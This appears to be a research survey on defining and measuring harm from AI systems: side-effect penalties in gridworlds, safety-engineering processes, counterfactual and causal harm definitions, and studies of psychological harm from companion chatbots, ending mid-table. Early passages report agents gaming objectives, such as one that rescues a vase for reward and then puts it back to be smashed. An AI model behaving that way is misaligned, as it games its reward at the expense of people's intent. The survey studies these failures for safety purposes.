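In one of the gridworlds, an agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step, and a box blocks the way. On the shorter route, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can never get it out again. On the longer route, it pushes the box to the side, where it can still push it back. If the routes take five and seven steps, the short one earns 45 points and the long one 43, so the agent takes the short one. Leike and colleagues also keep a score hidden from the agent, which deducts ten points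 for a box in a corner. On that score, the short route earns 35 points and the long one 43.

Now let d be **relative reachability**, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states of the world, and apply the penalty once, at the moment of the push. Suppose the push into the corner puts 40% of all states out of reach and the push to the side only 5%. With β = 10, the short route scores 45 − 4 = 41 and the long route 43 − 0.5 = 42.5, so the agent switches to the long route. The long route scores higher than the short one for any β above about 5.7. If β is too high, say 3,000, even the long route scores 43 − 150 = −107. The agent then does nothing, because standing still until the episode ends after 100 steps scores −100.

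The choice of measure matters as much as its weight. A cruder measure penalises the agent whenever it can't get back to the exact baseline state. Even after pushing the box to the side and back, the agent ends up on the wrong side of it, so it can't reach that state on either route. Both routes then carry the same penalty, and the agent goes back to pushing the box into the corner. In experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, the crude measure failed on the box problem with every baseline they tried, while relative reachability led to nearly optimal behaviour.

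A badly chosen baseline creates its own problems. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a hungry customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt rescued it, collected the reward and put the vase back to be smashed. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both results by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. They admit that this fails for a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash, so the agent gets no extra penalty for spilling coffee. Their exact method is also impractical for anything much larger than a gridworld.

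Researchers have mostly looked for side effects of language-model agents when evaluating a finished agent, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). One exception is *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), which tests a penalty on agents that do favours for one another at the possible expense of an absent team. Among favours that put that team at risk, the penalty cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the gain in safety came from helping less. When agents instead received automatic reports of the errors that earlier actions had caused, they seemed to keep granting favours but choose safer ways to do them.

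### From requirements to safety requirements

A general penalty avoids the need to list hazards, but engineers who build flight controls do list them, in a process that Bloomfield and Rushby divide into eight steps. For an autopilot, the engineers first describe the environment, including the weather, the pilots and how often each sensor fails. They then write the system requirements, which state what the autopilot should achieve, such as keeping the aircraft within a certain altitude range, but not how. In the hazard analysis, they look for circumstances in which the environment and these requirements together could lead to harm, such as the nose dropping without a command. They then derive safety requirements from the hazards, for instance that no single fault may cause a catastrophe.

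The fifth step, validation, checks that the safety requirements deal with all the hazards. The engineers usually have to repeat it, because remedies introduce new hazards. For example, a fire-suppression system in the electronics bay can fail, so it needs its own analysis. The engineers specify how the autopilot will work only after validation. They then build it, verify that it meets the requirements, and set out the whole argument in a safety case.

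Bloomfield and Rushby claim that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification. They attribute all such accidents to failures in validation, and sometimes in the steps before it. This is their reading of the accident record, but MCAS fits it well. If they are right, checking a system against its specification, however thoroughly, would miss the faults that caused these accidents.

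Machine learning makes the later steps hard as well. As Khlaaf puts it, the design of a model determines how it learns but not what it learns, so careful design gives much less assurance than it does for ordinary software. Testing alone can't provide the missing assurance. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that very high confidence also requires a thorough understanding of a system's inner workings, which nobody yet has for large learned models. They recommend surrounding such a model with simpler components, or "guards", that check its behaviour while it runs and keep it within limits that engineers have shown to be safe.

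### Systems without one function

Unlike an autopilot, which has a purpose and a place in an aircraft, a general-purpose model may write a poem one minute and summarise a medical record the next. Its developer doesn't know the environment it will be used in, so can't complete even the first step of the process. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the companies that build applications on such a model have to carry out the first five steps themselves. They note that US aviation authorities certify software only as part of a particular aircraft or engine.

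Khlaaf similarly notes that regulators approve specific aircraft designs and have no procedure for approving "vehicles" in general, so she considers it unproductive to begin by assessing a general model for every conceivable task. She proposes giving each use of the model an **operational design domain**, a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. Just as a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow, a model that is safe for drafting advertisements may not be safe for legal advice, so each intended use needs its own risk assessment.

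To describe a domain, an assessor works through five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which a hazard could arise, protected characteristics such as race or age, and the assets at stake. Khlaaf's example is a skin cancer classifier whose training data did not properly represent some groups. It may miss cancers on darker skin, a hazard she rates critical in severity and probable in frequency. Because her list includes age, anyone applying it to the scan reader would have had to ask about children.

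The proposal works best when a company builds a product for one purpose. For example, a pharmacy can restrict an assistant to questions about the medicines it sells and add a guard that blocks everything else. The proposal is much harder to apply to a chat assistant for the general public, because no list of intended uses will cover everything people ask. Bloomfield and Rushby also expect people to use systems in ways their makers did not plan. Habli suspects that developers leave the purpose vague partly by choice. He writes that they often present general-purpose AI as independent of context and deliberately avoid giving it a well-specified purpose.

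Habli also doubts that a clear context would be enough. Khlaaf's method needs a probability for every hazard, and she leaves open how to find it. A hospital that uses a general model to summarise discharge letters can describe its wards, staff and patients in detail, but it often has no access to the model's internals or the data behind it. It therefore can't accurately estimate how often a summary will omit a drug allergy, and the developer, who has that access, doesn't know the wards.

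## What counts as harm

Suppose an AI system drafts a hospital discharge letter and omits the patient's allergy to penicillin. Her family doctor then prescribes penicillin, and she reacts badly. She would have been fine if the letter had been complete, so the omission seems to have harmed her. This reasoning follows the **counterfactual comparative account**, which holds that an act or event harms someone if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes this as the most widely accepted definition of harm.

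Some philosophers define harm as causing a state that is bad in itself, such as pain, disease or death. Richens and colleagues object that a thief who takes half of a lottery winner's money harms the winner, even though the winner is still rich. The comparative account handles the theft easily. It has more trouble with the letter if the hospital can show that the doctor would have prescribed penicillin without any letter.

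### Where the simple comparison fails

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, take their first test case from the philosopher Bradley. Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so he would have been no better off. If an event harms someone only when he would have been better off without it, the heart attack did Batman no harm, which seems absurd. Philosophers call this **pre-emption**, where one cause does the damage before another can. Beckers and colleagues also describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, when rebels nearby were about to kill everyone in it. The refugees would have died either way, but the drone surely harmed them.

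The account has the opposite problem when someone withholds a benefit they didn't owe, because it counts this as harm. For example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the simple comparison implies that Batman has harmed him. By the same comparison, an AI system would harm everyone it could have helped but didn't.

A surgeon's incision raises a different difficulty. Suppose a surgeon opens a patient's abdomen to remove an appendix that would otherwise burst and kill her. The operation leaves her with a week of pain and a permanent scar. She is far better off on balance, so the account implies that the operation did not harm her, and most people would agree. But the cut is still a wound, and a surgeon who made the same cut in the wrong patient would plainly do harm. We need a way to say that the cut is bad for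 the patient in some way even though the operation is good for her.

Bradley concluded from such puzzles that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions. Both groups of researchers disagree, pointing out that the same puzzles arise in the study of causation, where formal tools for handling them already exist.

### Measuring harm against a default action

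Richens and colleagues keep the comparative account but let the user choose the baseline. Instead of always asking what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, they compare its action a with a **default action** ā, such as giving a placebo or following the usual clinical guideline. If x stands for the circumstances, y for the actual outcome and U for the person's utility, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y\* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)},

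where the sum runs over every outcome y\* that the default action might have produced. In words, it is the expected value of counterfactual utility minus actual utility, with zero in place of any negative difference. To predict the harm of an action in advance, one averages h over the outcomes that the action may have.

The probabilities in the formula have to come from a causal model, a set of equations that determine the outcome from the action and hidden facts about the person. What happened to a patient gives some evidence about those facts. To work out what would have happened to the same patient under a different action, one changes the action in the equations and keeps the hidden facts the same.

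The paper's main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover by themselves. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction that nobody can foresee. The results for every 100 patients are as follows.

| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 50 | 80 | 80 |
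| Survivors who would have died untreated | – | 30 | 40 |
| Deaths among patients who would have lived untreated | – | 0 | 10 |

A system that considers only survival cannot tell the two treatments apart. But if survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. This difference appears because negative differences in utility are replaced with zero. Without that step, the 40 patients whom treatment 2 saves would offset the ten it kills, and each treatment would show a net gain of 0.3.

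The figure of 0.1 also depends on Richens and colleagues' assumption that the allergy is unrelated to the ability to survive the disease, so half of the 20 patients with the allergy would have lived untreated. If all 20 would have died without treatment, treatment 2 would cause no harm by this measure, even though its death rate would be the same.

Richens and colleagues make a system avoid harm by having it maximise U − λh, its utility minus the harm weighted by λ. Any λ above zero makes the system prefer treatment 1, but a large λ can be dangerous when treatment 1 is unavailable. Treatment 2 then scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so a system with λ above 3 would withhold treatment 2 and let 30 more patients in every 100 die.

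In less extreme cases, the penalty can reduce harm with little loss of benefit. Richens and colleagues applied it to a statistical model of aripiprazole, a drug for schizoaffective patients, and counted a patient as harmed if her symptoms improved less than they would have without the drug. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg a day. A somewhat lower dose reduced the expected harm by 90% and the average benefit by only 2%. The model's utility covers only symptoms, so the calculation leaves out the drug's side effects.

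Avoiding harm is also different from avoiding risk. In another example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of about $100, though the amount is uncertain. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the clever trade, because it treats the ordinary swings of the market as if it had caused them. If the penalty is strong enough, it cancels the investment. An assistant that penalises harm never cancels, and with a high enough λ it makes the trade. If λ is below about 12, however, the penalty is too weak to prevent a reckless gamble, and the assistant multiplies the investment by 20.

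### What the measure does with the hard cases

Measuring harm against a default action resolves the golf club example. Nobody expects Batman to give the clubs away, so the default is to keep them, and doing so causes no harm. If Batman ran a golf shop and Robin had paid in advance, the default would be to hand the clubs over, and keeping them would be a harm.

To handle pre-emption, Richens and colleagues add a refinement called **path-specific harm**, which counts only some of the routes by which an action affects a person. If Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them, the total harm of the theft is zero, because Bob would have lost them anyway. The direct harm is measured against a case in which Alice does not steal the clubs and Eve still behaves as she actually did, stealing nothing. Bob would keep his clubs in that case, so Alice's theft directly harmed him.

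The same refinement applies to the surgeon. Let full health have a utility of 1, life with a scar 0.9 and death 0. The operation's total harm is zero, because without it the patient would have died. The direct harm of the incision is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, because the patient would have had full health if the surgeon had not cut and the appendix had still not burst. The operation can therefore cause direct harm without causing harm overall.

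The mathematics doesn't determine whether to measure direct harm or total harm. Richens and colleagues discuss two stories with the same causal structure. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which prevents a thief from stealing two. In the other, she shoots Bob painlessly because a torturer is about to kill him slowly. They use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting, because Alice shot Bob in order to prevent the torture. Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets the modeller tailor the result. The criticism is fair, since a company whose product had injured someone would have an incentive to choose the causal path on which it did no harm.

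### Why a record of outcomes is not enough

Standard machine-learning systems maximise what Richens and colleagues call a **factual objective**, the average of a score that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. One can compute this average from data without knowing what would otherwise have happened. The paper's central theorem is about the limits of these objectives.

The theorem relies on a weak standard of harmfulness. An action is "strictly harmful" if another available action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. An objective is strictly harmful if a system could maximise it and still choose such an action. According to the theorem, every factual objective becomes strictly harmful under some change in how actions lead to outcomes, even if the system retrains fully on data from the changed world.

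The result assumes that the system has at least two actions besides the default, and that the person's preferences depend on outcomes as well as actions. More exactly, for any two of these actions, the best outcome of either must be better than the worst outcome of the other. A patient who would rather die treated than live untreated violates this condition. The proof also assumes that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome, and it measures harm against a fixed default.

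An invented case shows how a factual objective can go wrong. Suppose a hospital learns about the allergy and tells its system to score a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1. The system then correctly chooses treatment 1. Later, the disease changes and the two treatments swap effects, so that treatment 1 cures 80% and kills 20%, while treatment 2 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Survival is still 80% with either treatment, so the new data look the same as the old. The system keeps choosing treatment 1, which now kills ten patients in every 100 who would have lived untreated.

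The theorem shows that a harmful shift of this kind exists, but not that every shift is harmful or that harmful ones are common. An objective also counts as strictly harmful if it merely gives a harmful action the same score as a harmless one, as survival does with the two treatments. Richens and colleagues prove that the penalised utility U − λh is never strictly harmful in any environment, but a system using it needs a correct causal model of that environment. After the swap, a system with the old model would make the same mistake as the hospital's system. The theorem is therefore a good reason to want causal models, but it does not guarantee that a system with one will avoid harm.

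### Causes and a default utility

Beckers and colleagues approach the hard cases through a formal definition of causation. They also use a baseline, but it is a **default utility**, the level of well-being a person could reasonably expect, rather than a default action. An event harms someone if she ends up below that level and she got this outcome instead of a better one because the event happened instead of some alternative.

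To test for causation, the modeller replaces the event with the alternative and checks whether the outcome changes. The modeller may hold other facts at their actual values. In Batman's case, the cannonball did not kill him because he had already died of a heart attack. If the modeller removes the heart attack but holds fixed that the cannonball did not kill him, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and if the default is being alive, it harmed him. In the golf clubs example, the default is Robin's life without them, and he suffers no harm because he is never worse off than that.

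Suppose an automated car detects a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead. The driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him slightly. If it had done nothing, the collision would have injured him much more. The car still harmed Bob if his default is to be unhurt, because he escapes injury in the imagined case where the car does not steer into the fence and we hold fixed that it did not hit the vehicle. Beckers and colleagues deny that the car did him **strict harm**, because the real alternative was worse. Its maker can admit the harm and argue that it was justified.

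The surgeon's incision has the same structure. The patient ends up at 0.9, below a default of full health. If one removes the incision and holds fixed that the appendix did not burst, she reaches 1. The incision is therefore a harm but not a strict harm, which is close to what most people would say. But the verdict depends on the model. If one models the burst appendix as part of the outcome rather than as a separate fact that can be held fixed, the only alternative to surgery is death, and the incision does no harm.

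People can also disagree about which default to use. Failing to tip a waiter harms him in the United States, where his income depends on tips, but arguably not in much of Europe. People who disagree about whether a doctor harms a suffering patient by ending her life may be using different defaults. Beckers and colleagues also imagine a system that finds brain tumours more accurately than doctors but misses one that a doctor would have caught. The patient's family compares his death with what would have followed from the diagnosis a doctor would probably have made. The hospital argues that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes under that policy. Bob disagrees with the carmaker for a similar reason. He thinks the car should have alerted him, and if his driving is as good as he claims, adding that option to the model makes the harm strict.

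Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility a strength because it shows exactly what the parties disagree about. That is useful in a courtroom but less satisfactory for a safety standard, because someone has to set the default before an accident and defend it afterwards to the people who were hurt.

Richens and colleagues offer several counterexamples to the causal definition. Suppose Alice steals money from Bob's account and Eve, out of pity, gives him the same amount. Bob is back at his default, so the definition implies that the theft did not harm him. The definition can also count an action as harmful when it seems not to be. Suppose a soldier is drowning while two enemy marksmen watch. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. The definition lets us hold fixed that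 the first marksman did not fire, in which case a rescue would have succeeded. The officer therefore counts as having harmed the soldier, even though he could not have saved him.

The definition also leads to a different conclusion about the two treatments, because it compares what a doctor did with every alternative in the model, including the other drug. Of the 20 patients in 100 who die after treatment 1, 16 would have survived treatment 2, so by this definition the doctor harmed them, even though they would have died untreated. That may be the right standard for a doctor who could have known which patients were allergic, but in this example nobody can know.

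Beckers and colleagues offer their own counterexample. A doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the harm is zero because the doctor did exactly that. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison, and that to find out whether the drug harmed the patient, one should compare it with no drug.

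Both definitions require choosing a baseline, so deciding between them is partly a practical matter. The causal definition seems better suited to investigating a single accident with several possible causes, where the model has few variables. It is hard to compute for larger models, and Richens and colleagues note that it cannot handle continuous quantities, such as a dose. Their measure is easier to use to compare treatments or policies across many people.

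### Experts who would have been right alone

The head-scan software leaves fewer adults injured than the night doctors did, but it may still harm some who would have been fine with the doctors. It misses 38 adult bleeds each year, and 19 adults are injured as a result. If the doctors' mistakes were unrelated to the software's, the doctors would have caught nine-tenths of those bleeds, and about 17 of the 19 adults would have been fine. If the software misses only bleeds that are too faint for anybody to see, the doctors would have missed them too, and all 19 would still have been injured.

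In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) try to limit this kind of harm in advance. They study software that gives an expert a shortlist of possible answers and requires her to choose from it. Shortlists often improve accuracy because they exclude tempting wrong answers. But when a shortlist omits the right answer, an expert who would have found it on her own can't choose it.

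Nobody can observe the same expert making the same decision both with and without the list. Straitouri and colleagues therefore assume that shortening a list never turns a right choice into a wrong one, as long as the right answer is still on it. Under this assumption, harm occurs exactly when the expert was right without the list and the list omits the right answer, and one can count such cases before anyone uses the software. With 1,000 test cases and a cap of 1%, their method makes the lists long enough that this happens in at most nine of those cases.

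No experiment can check that assumption, because it concerns what the same person would have done in two situations. Straitouri and colleagues also offer a weaker version that concerns average success rates and can be tested by experiment. This version gives only a range for the harm, which they found is often wide.

The study tested the method on more than 200,000 answers from people identifying the contents of distorted photographs. Every setting that shortened the lists caused some harm. When harm was capped at 1%, the most accurate settings exceeded the cap, so the most accurate aid was not the least harmful. Mislabeling a photograph in the study hurt nobody, and all errors were treated as equally bad. It is not yet known whether the trade-off is similar in medicine, where one missed diagnosis can matter more than many false alarms.

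### Harm in a formal specification

A more ambitious use of these definitions is to prove that a system will not cause harm. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose combining three components: a model of the world, a formal specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification in that model. One example they give of a specification is that the system never takes an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. Making this precise requires formal definitions of harm and causation, and they cite the work of Beckers and colleagues as a candidate (Halpern is an author of both papers).

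Such a proof is only as reliable as its model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, this lower bound is about 37%.

A specification for a narrow system can often avoid the general notion of harm. A car can have rules about collisions, and software that designs medicines can have a limit on how dangerous a molecule may be. It is much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on countless facts about the person who follows it, and people sometimes disagree about whether she was harmed at all. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice that it "believes" to be harmful, but this would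 require a way to find out what it "believes".

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) examine how much an outsider can learn about this by watching what a system does and what happens next. They define a belief as a probability in a causal model that would explain the system's behaviour, and they make no claim about what happens inside the system. They assume that the system chooses the best option according to its model, and that the model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where people have observed the system.

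Even then, behaviour sets limits on the harm that a system expects its decisions to cause but does not fix the amount. The two treatments show why. An observer can see that half of the untreated patients survive and that 80% of the treated ones do. The 20 in 100 who die under treatment might all have died anyway, or they might all have lived. The expected harm could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.2 for either treatment, and the observer cannot tell which treatment the system considers more harmful. (The formula printed in the paper would give treatment 1 a harm of at least 0.3, which contradicts the paper's own definition, so this range comes from the definition.)

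The paper's introduction is too pessimistic in claiming that one cannot infer a system's view of its harm from behaviour alone. If 99% of treated patients survive, the expected harm is at most 0.01, however the system models the disease. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if part of the environment changes in an unknown way, no amount of earlier behaviour lets an observer rule out any decision, including the most harmful one.

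### People, property, the environment and the system

Both formal definitions measure harm to someone who has a utility function. They suit TAILOR's first category, human beings, and the utility can cover distress as well as injury. They suit property almost as well, because a thief who takes someone's golf clubs lowers the owner's well-being, even though the clubs have none of their own.

Harm to the environment is harder to account for. If a factory's control system lets waste into a lake, the people who fish or swim there are worse off, and we can compare their lives with a default of clean water. But thousands of people may use the lake, each with a small loss or a small chance of a large one. Beckers and colleagues argue that adding up individual harms, weighted by their probability, is not always appropriate. They also mention the difficulty of deciding how much weight to give future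 generations. A formal proof would also need a model of the lake, and Dalrymple and colleagues list ecosystems among the things that may be too complex for people to model by hand. If a lake matters apart from its value to people, its loss is a harm that TAILOR's definition does not cover, because the definition includes only things that people may value.

The AI system itself counts in the same way as the golf clubs. If a delivery robot swerves into a canal to avoid a child, its owner suffers a harm, although a justified one. Normal wear on the robot does not harm him under any sensible default, because he expected it when he bought the robot. TAILOR ranks harm to humans above harm to other things, which gives the right answer here. A single utility function that added up everyone's losses might not, because the loss of an expensive enough robot could outweigh a small enough injury. But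 if the ranking allows no exceptions, the owner would have to sacrifice any number of robots to spare one child a bruise. TAILOR does not specify how strict the ranking is.

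## Psychological harm

Suppose Daniel moves to a city where he knows nobody. He installs a companion chatbot, an app that plays the part of a friend or partner, and soon talks to it for an hour every evening. A year later he feels lonelier than when he arrived. Whether the app has harmed him depends on how lonely he would have been without it, which nobody knows.

TAILOR's definition lists psychological harm alongside physical harm but does not explain it. A workable definition is a lasting loss, relative to a stated baseline, in a person's emotional well-being, control over their own life or relationships with other people. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists losses in all three among the basic harms that AI companions might cause, which also include deception and death. This definition excludes brief distress, such as a bad evening, but sets no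 exact minimum duration.

### Distress, offence, persuasion and dependence

Distress and offence can turn into harm through repetition, or in someone who is already unwell, but neither is a lasting loss in itself. Daniel may cry in distress when the chatbot asks about his late father, but feel better for it the next day. He may take offence if it makes a crude joke about his religion, and forget it by morning. Persuasion changes what someone believes or does, and the change can be for the better, as when the chatbot talks Daniel into joining a football club.

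Dependence is the hardest to tell apart from harm. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines "emotional overreliance" as seeking emotional support in a way that has become compulsive or exclusive, or that weakens a person's autonomy. It classifies the bad consequences separately, as "relational harm". Annotators read 114 conversations, excluding pure role-play, that 110 adults had donated from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one sign of overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations (72) and visible harm in 10.5% (12), so at least 60 of the conversations with signs of overreliance showed no visible harm. The harm figure may be too low, because a transcript contains only what the user chose to tell the chatbot.

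### A clinical definition and a legal one

Clinicians have long had to separate heavy use of something from a disorder. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, apply that tradition to chatbots. They define problematic use as a pattern that a person finds difficult to regulate and that interferes with other parts of life. The signs come from criteria for substance and behavioural disorders:

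- preoccupation with the activity
- distress when it is unavailable
- needing more of it for the same satisfaction
- losing control over the time spent
- doing worse at work, in study or socially
- losing other interests
- using it to escape a low mood.

Under this definition, the amount of time someone spends with a chatbot does not by itself make their use a problem. Daniel's hour every evening is fine if he can skip it when a colleague invites him out, but even twenty minutes could be a problem if he hides it, has tried to stop and keeps losing sleep. The definition covers only part of psychological harm. For example, someone whose delusion is confirmed by a chatbot over a few days may have no trouble regulating their use.

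Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the distortion works "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", leads to a decision the person would not otherwise have made, and "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" that person or others "significant harm". The European Commission's 2021 draft referred instead to "physical or psychological harm". The final wording can also cover financial loss, but it requires the harm to be significant.

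If Daniel cancels a dinner after the chatbot says it will be hurt by his going out, the chatbot may well have used a manipulative technique and changed his decision, but one missed dinner is hardly significant harm. If this happens every week until his colleagues stop inviting him, the harm may be significant, but a regulator would still have to link it to the technique. Daniel could also meet every clinical criterion with a chatbot that never manipulated or deceived him, and the ban would not apply. The law's one advantage over a diagnosis is that likely harm is enough, so a regulator can act before anyone falls ill.

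### Why it is hard to establish

Psychological harm can be harder to detect and trace to a cause than physical injury. When a car breaks a cyclist's leg, an X-ray shows the break, and everyone agrees that the leg was whole that morning. Daniel's loneliness grew over about a year of evenings, none of which did him noticeable damage, and a reviewer who read any one of the conversations might find it kind. His job, health and friendships also changed that year, and each affects how lonely he feels.

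The effect also depends on the user. "I'm always here for you" may comfort a nurse after a night shift but give someone else one more reason not to call his sister. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 adult users of Character.AI. More intensive use was associated with higher well-being overall, but people who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being (regression coefficient −0.48), especially if they used the chatbot intensively or told it a great deal about themselves. Because the survey was conducted at one point in time, it cannot show whether using the chatbot for companionship made people unhappy or unhappy people sought companionship. People with fewer friends were more likely to use the chatbot this way, which suggests that at least part of the link comes from lonely people seeking companionship.

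AI companions can cause psychological harm even when they also help. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports relief from loneliness in experiments lasting from a single session to seven days. A user may feel better every evening and still be worse off after a year, if the relief removes their reason to go out and meet people. If they were asked at bedtime whether the app helps, they could truthfully say yes, and their answer would miss the long-term harm.

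Knox and colleagues compare how the user fares against two baselines, a world without the companion app and one in which somebody designed it more responsibly. Without the app, Daniel might have joined a choir, or he might have watched videos alone. A more responsible app might have reminded him to ring his sister. If he is better off than he would be with no app but worse off than with the more responsible one, he is harmed under their definition. Yet they also write that a failure to benefit is not a harm, which seems to imply that he is not harmed in this case.

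### Trials and long studies

The comparison group in a randomised trial provides a baseline by showing what would have happened otherwise. Chatbot trials differ in the baseline they use.

The most detailed study is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers had 2,028 British adults talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made the model warmer or colder in five steps with a **steering vector**, a pattern they added to or subtracted from its internal activity. The warm versions claimed to have feelings and life experiences and showed interest in a relationship. Another 1,506 people talked to a model only once.

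On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the warm versions 7.4 points more engaging than the cold ones on average. The gap fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. But sadness at the end of a conversation, a sign of attachment, was about 6 points higher with the warm versions and grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Their sense that the model understood them declined. Kirk and colleagues see signs that people kept wanting something they liked less and less, and they found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health after four weeks.

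These are warning signs, but none of them is a lasting loss. Sadness when a conversation ends is a sign of attachment, and a lack of benefit over a month is not damage. The participants also resembled the British population as a whole and talked for a few minutes a day because a study had asked them to, whereas Daniel came to the app because he was lonely and stays for an hour.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The trial assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by text or with one of two voices, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Because every condition involved a chatbot, this comparison could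 not detect a harm or benefit common to all of them.

The clearest benefit comes from an app designed to improve well-being. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial over a university semester, app users reported more positive feelings than the control group by week six, a modest difference of 0.33 standard deviations. Loneliness fell in both groups, but faster among app users. The researchers suspect that much of this came from the app encouraging people to do things in the real world, such as thanking somebody. If so, Daniel might benefit from an app that got him out of the house, but not from one that kept him talking.

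Six weeks is still a short time to study a harm that builds up slowly. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who increased such use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. The second link appeared only with a single survey question about isolation, but chatbot use predicted no decline on a broader measure of social connection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory, and only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*.

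In *Living with AI Companions*, the Stanford-led group behind the Character.AI survey followed up with its users (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The group surveyed 1,182 people and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Engagement at the start had no significant direct link with later well-being, but it had a very small indirect one. People who used the chatbot heavily at the start tended to keep doing so, and continued heavy use was associated with lower well-being. Through this route, one standard deviation more engagement at the start corresponded to well-being that was 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower.

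Heavier users also spent less time with other people, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that this largely explains their lower well-being. The claim in the study's subtitle that companionship lowers well-being "Through Lower Human Interaction" is stronger than the design can support, because the follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being all at once. The chatbot may have displaced Daniel's friends, or he may have felt low, stopped seeing them and had more evenings free for the chatbot.

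People's reasons for using a chatbot may matter more than how much they use it. Suh and colleagues asked 114 adults why they used AI, then surveyed them again a year later. Stronger motives of every kind, even practical ones, predicted more problematic use. Using AI to manage feelings explained more of this link than frequency of use did. However, they measured problematic use only in the second survey, so some participants may already have had the problem at the time of the first.

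None of these studies could provide much evidence about rare and severe harm. If a chatbot contributed to a psychotic episode in one user in 100,000, we would expect 0.02 cases in a trial with 2,028 participants and 1,000 cases among 100 million users. The evidence on this kind of harm comes from simulated users and court cases.

### Simulated crises

When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o in early 2026, many users complained that its successors had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) compared GPT-4o with two later models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts, and each model went through each conversation five times. Another language model scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on clinical criteria.

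| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

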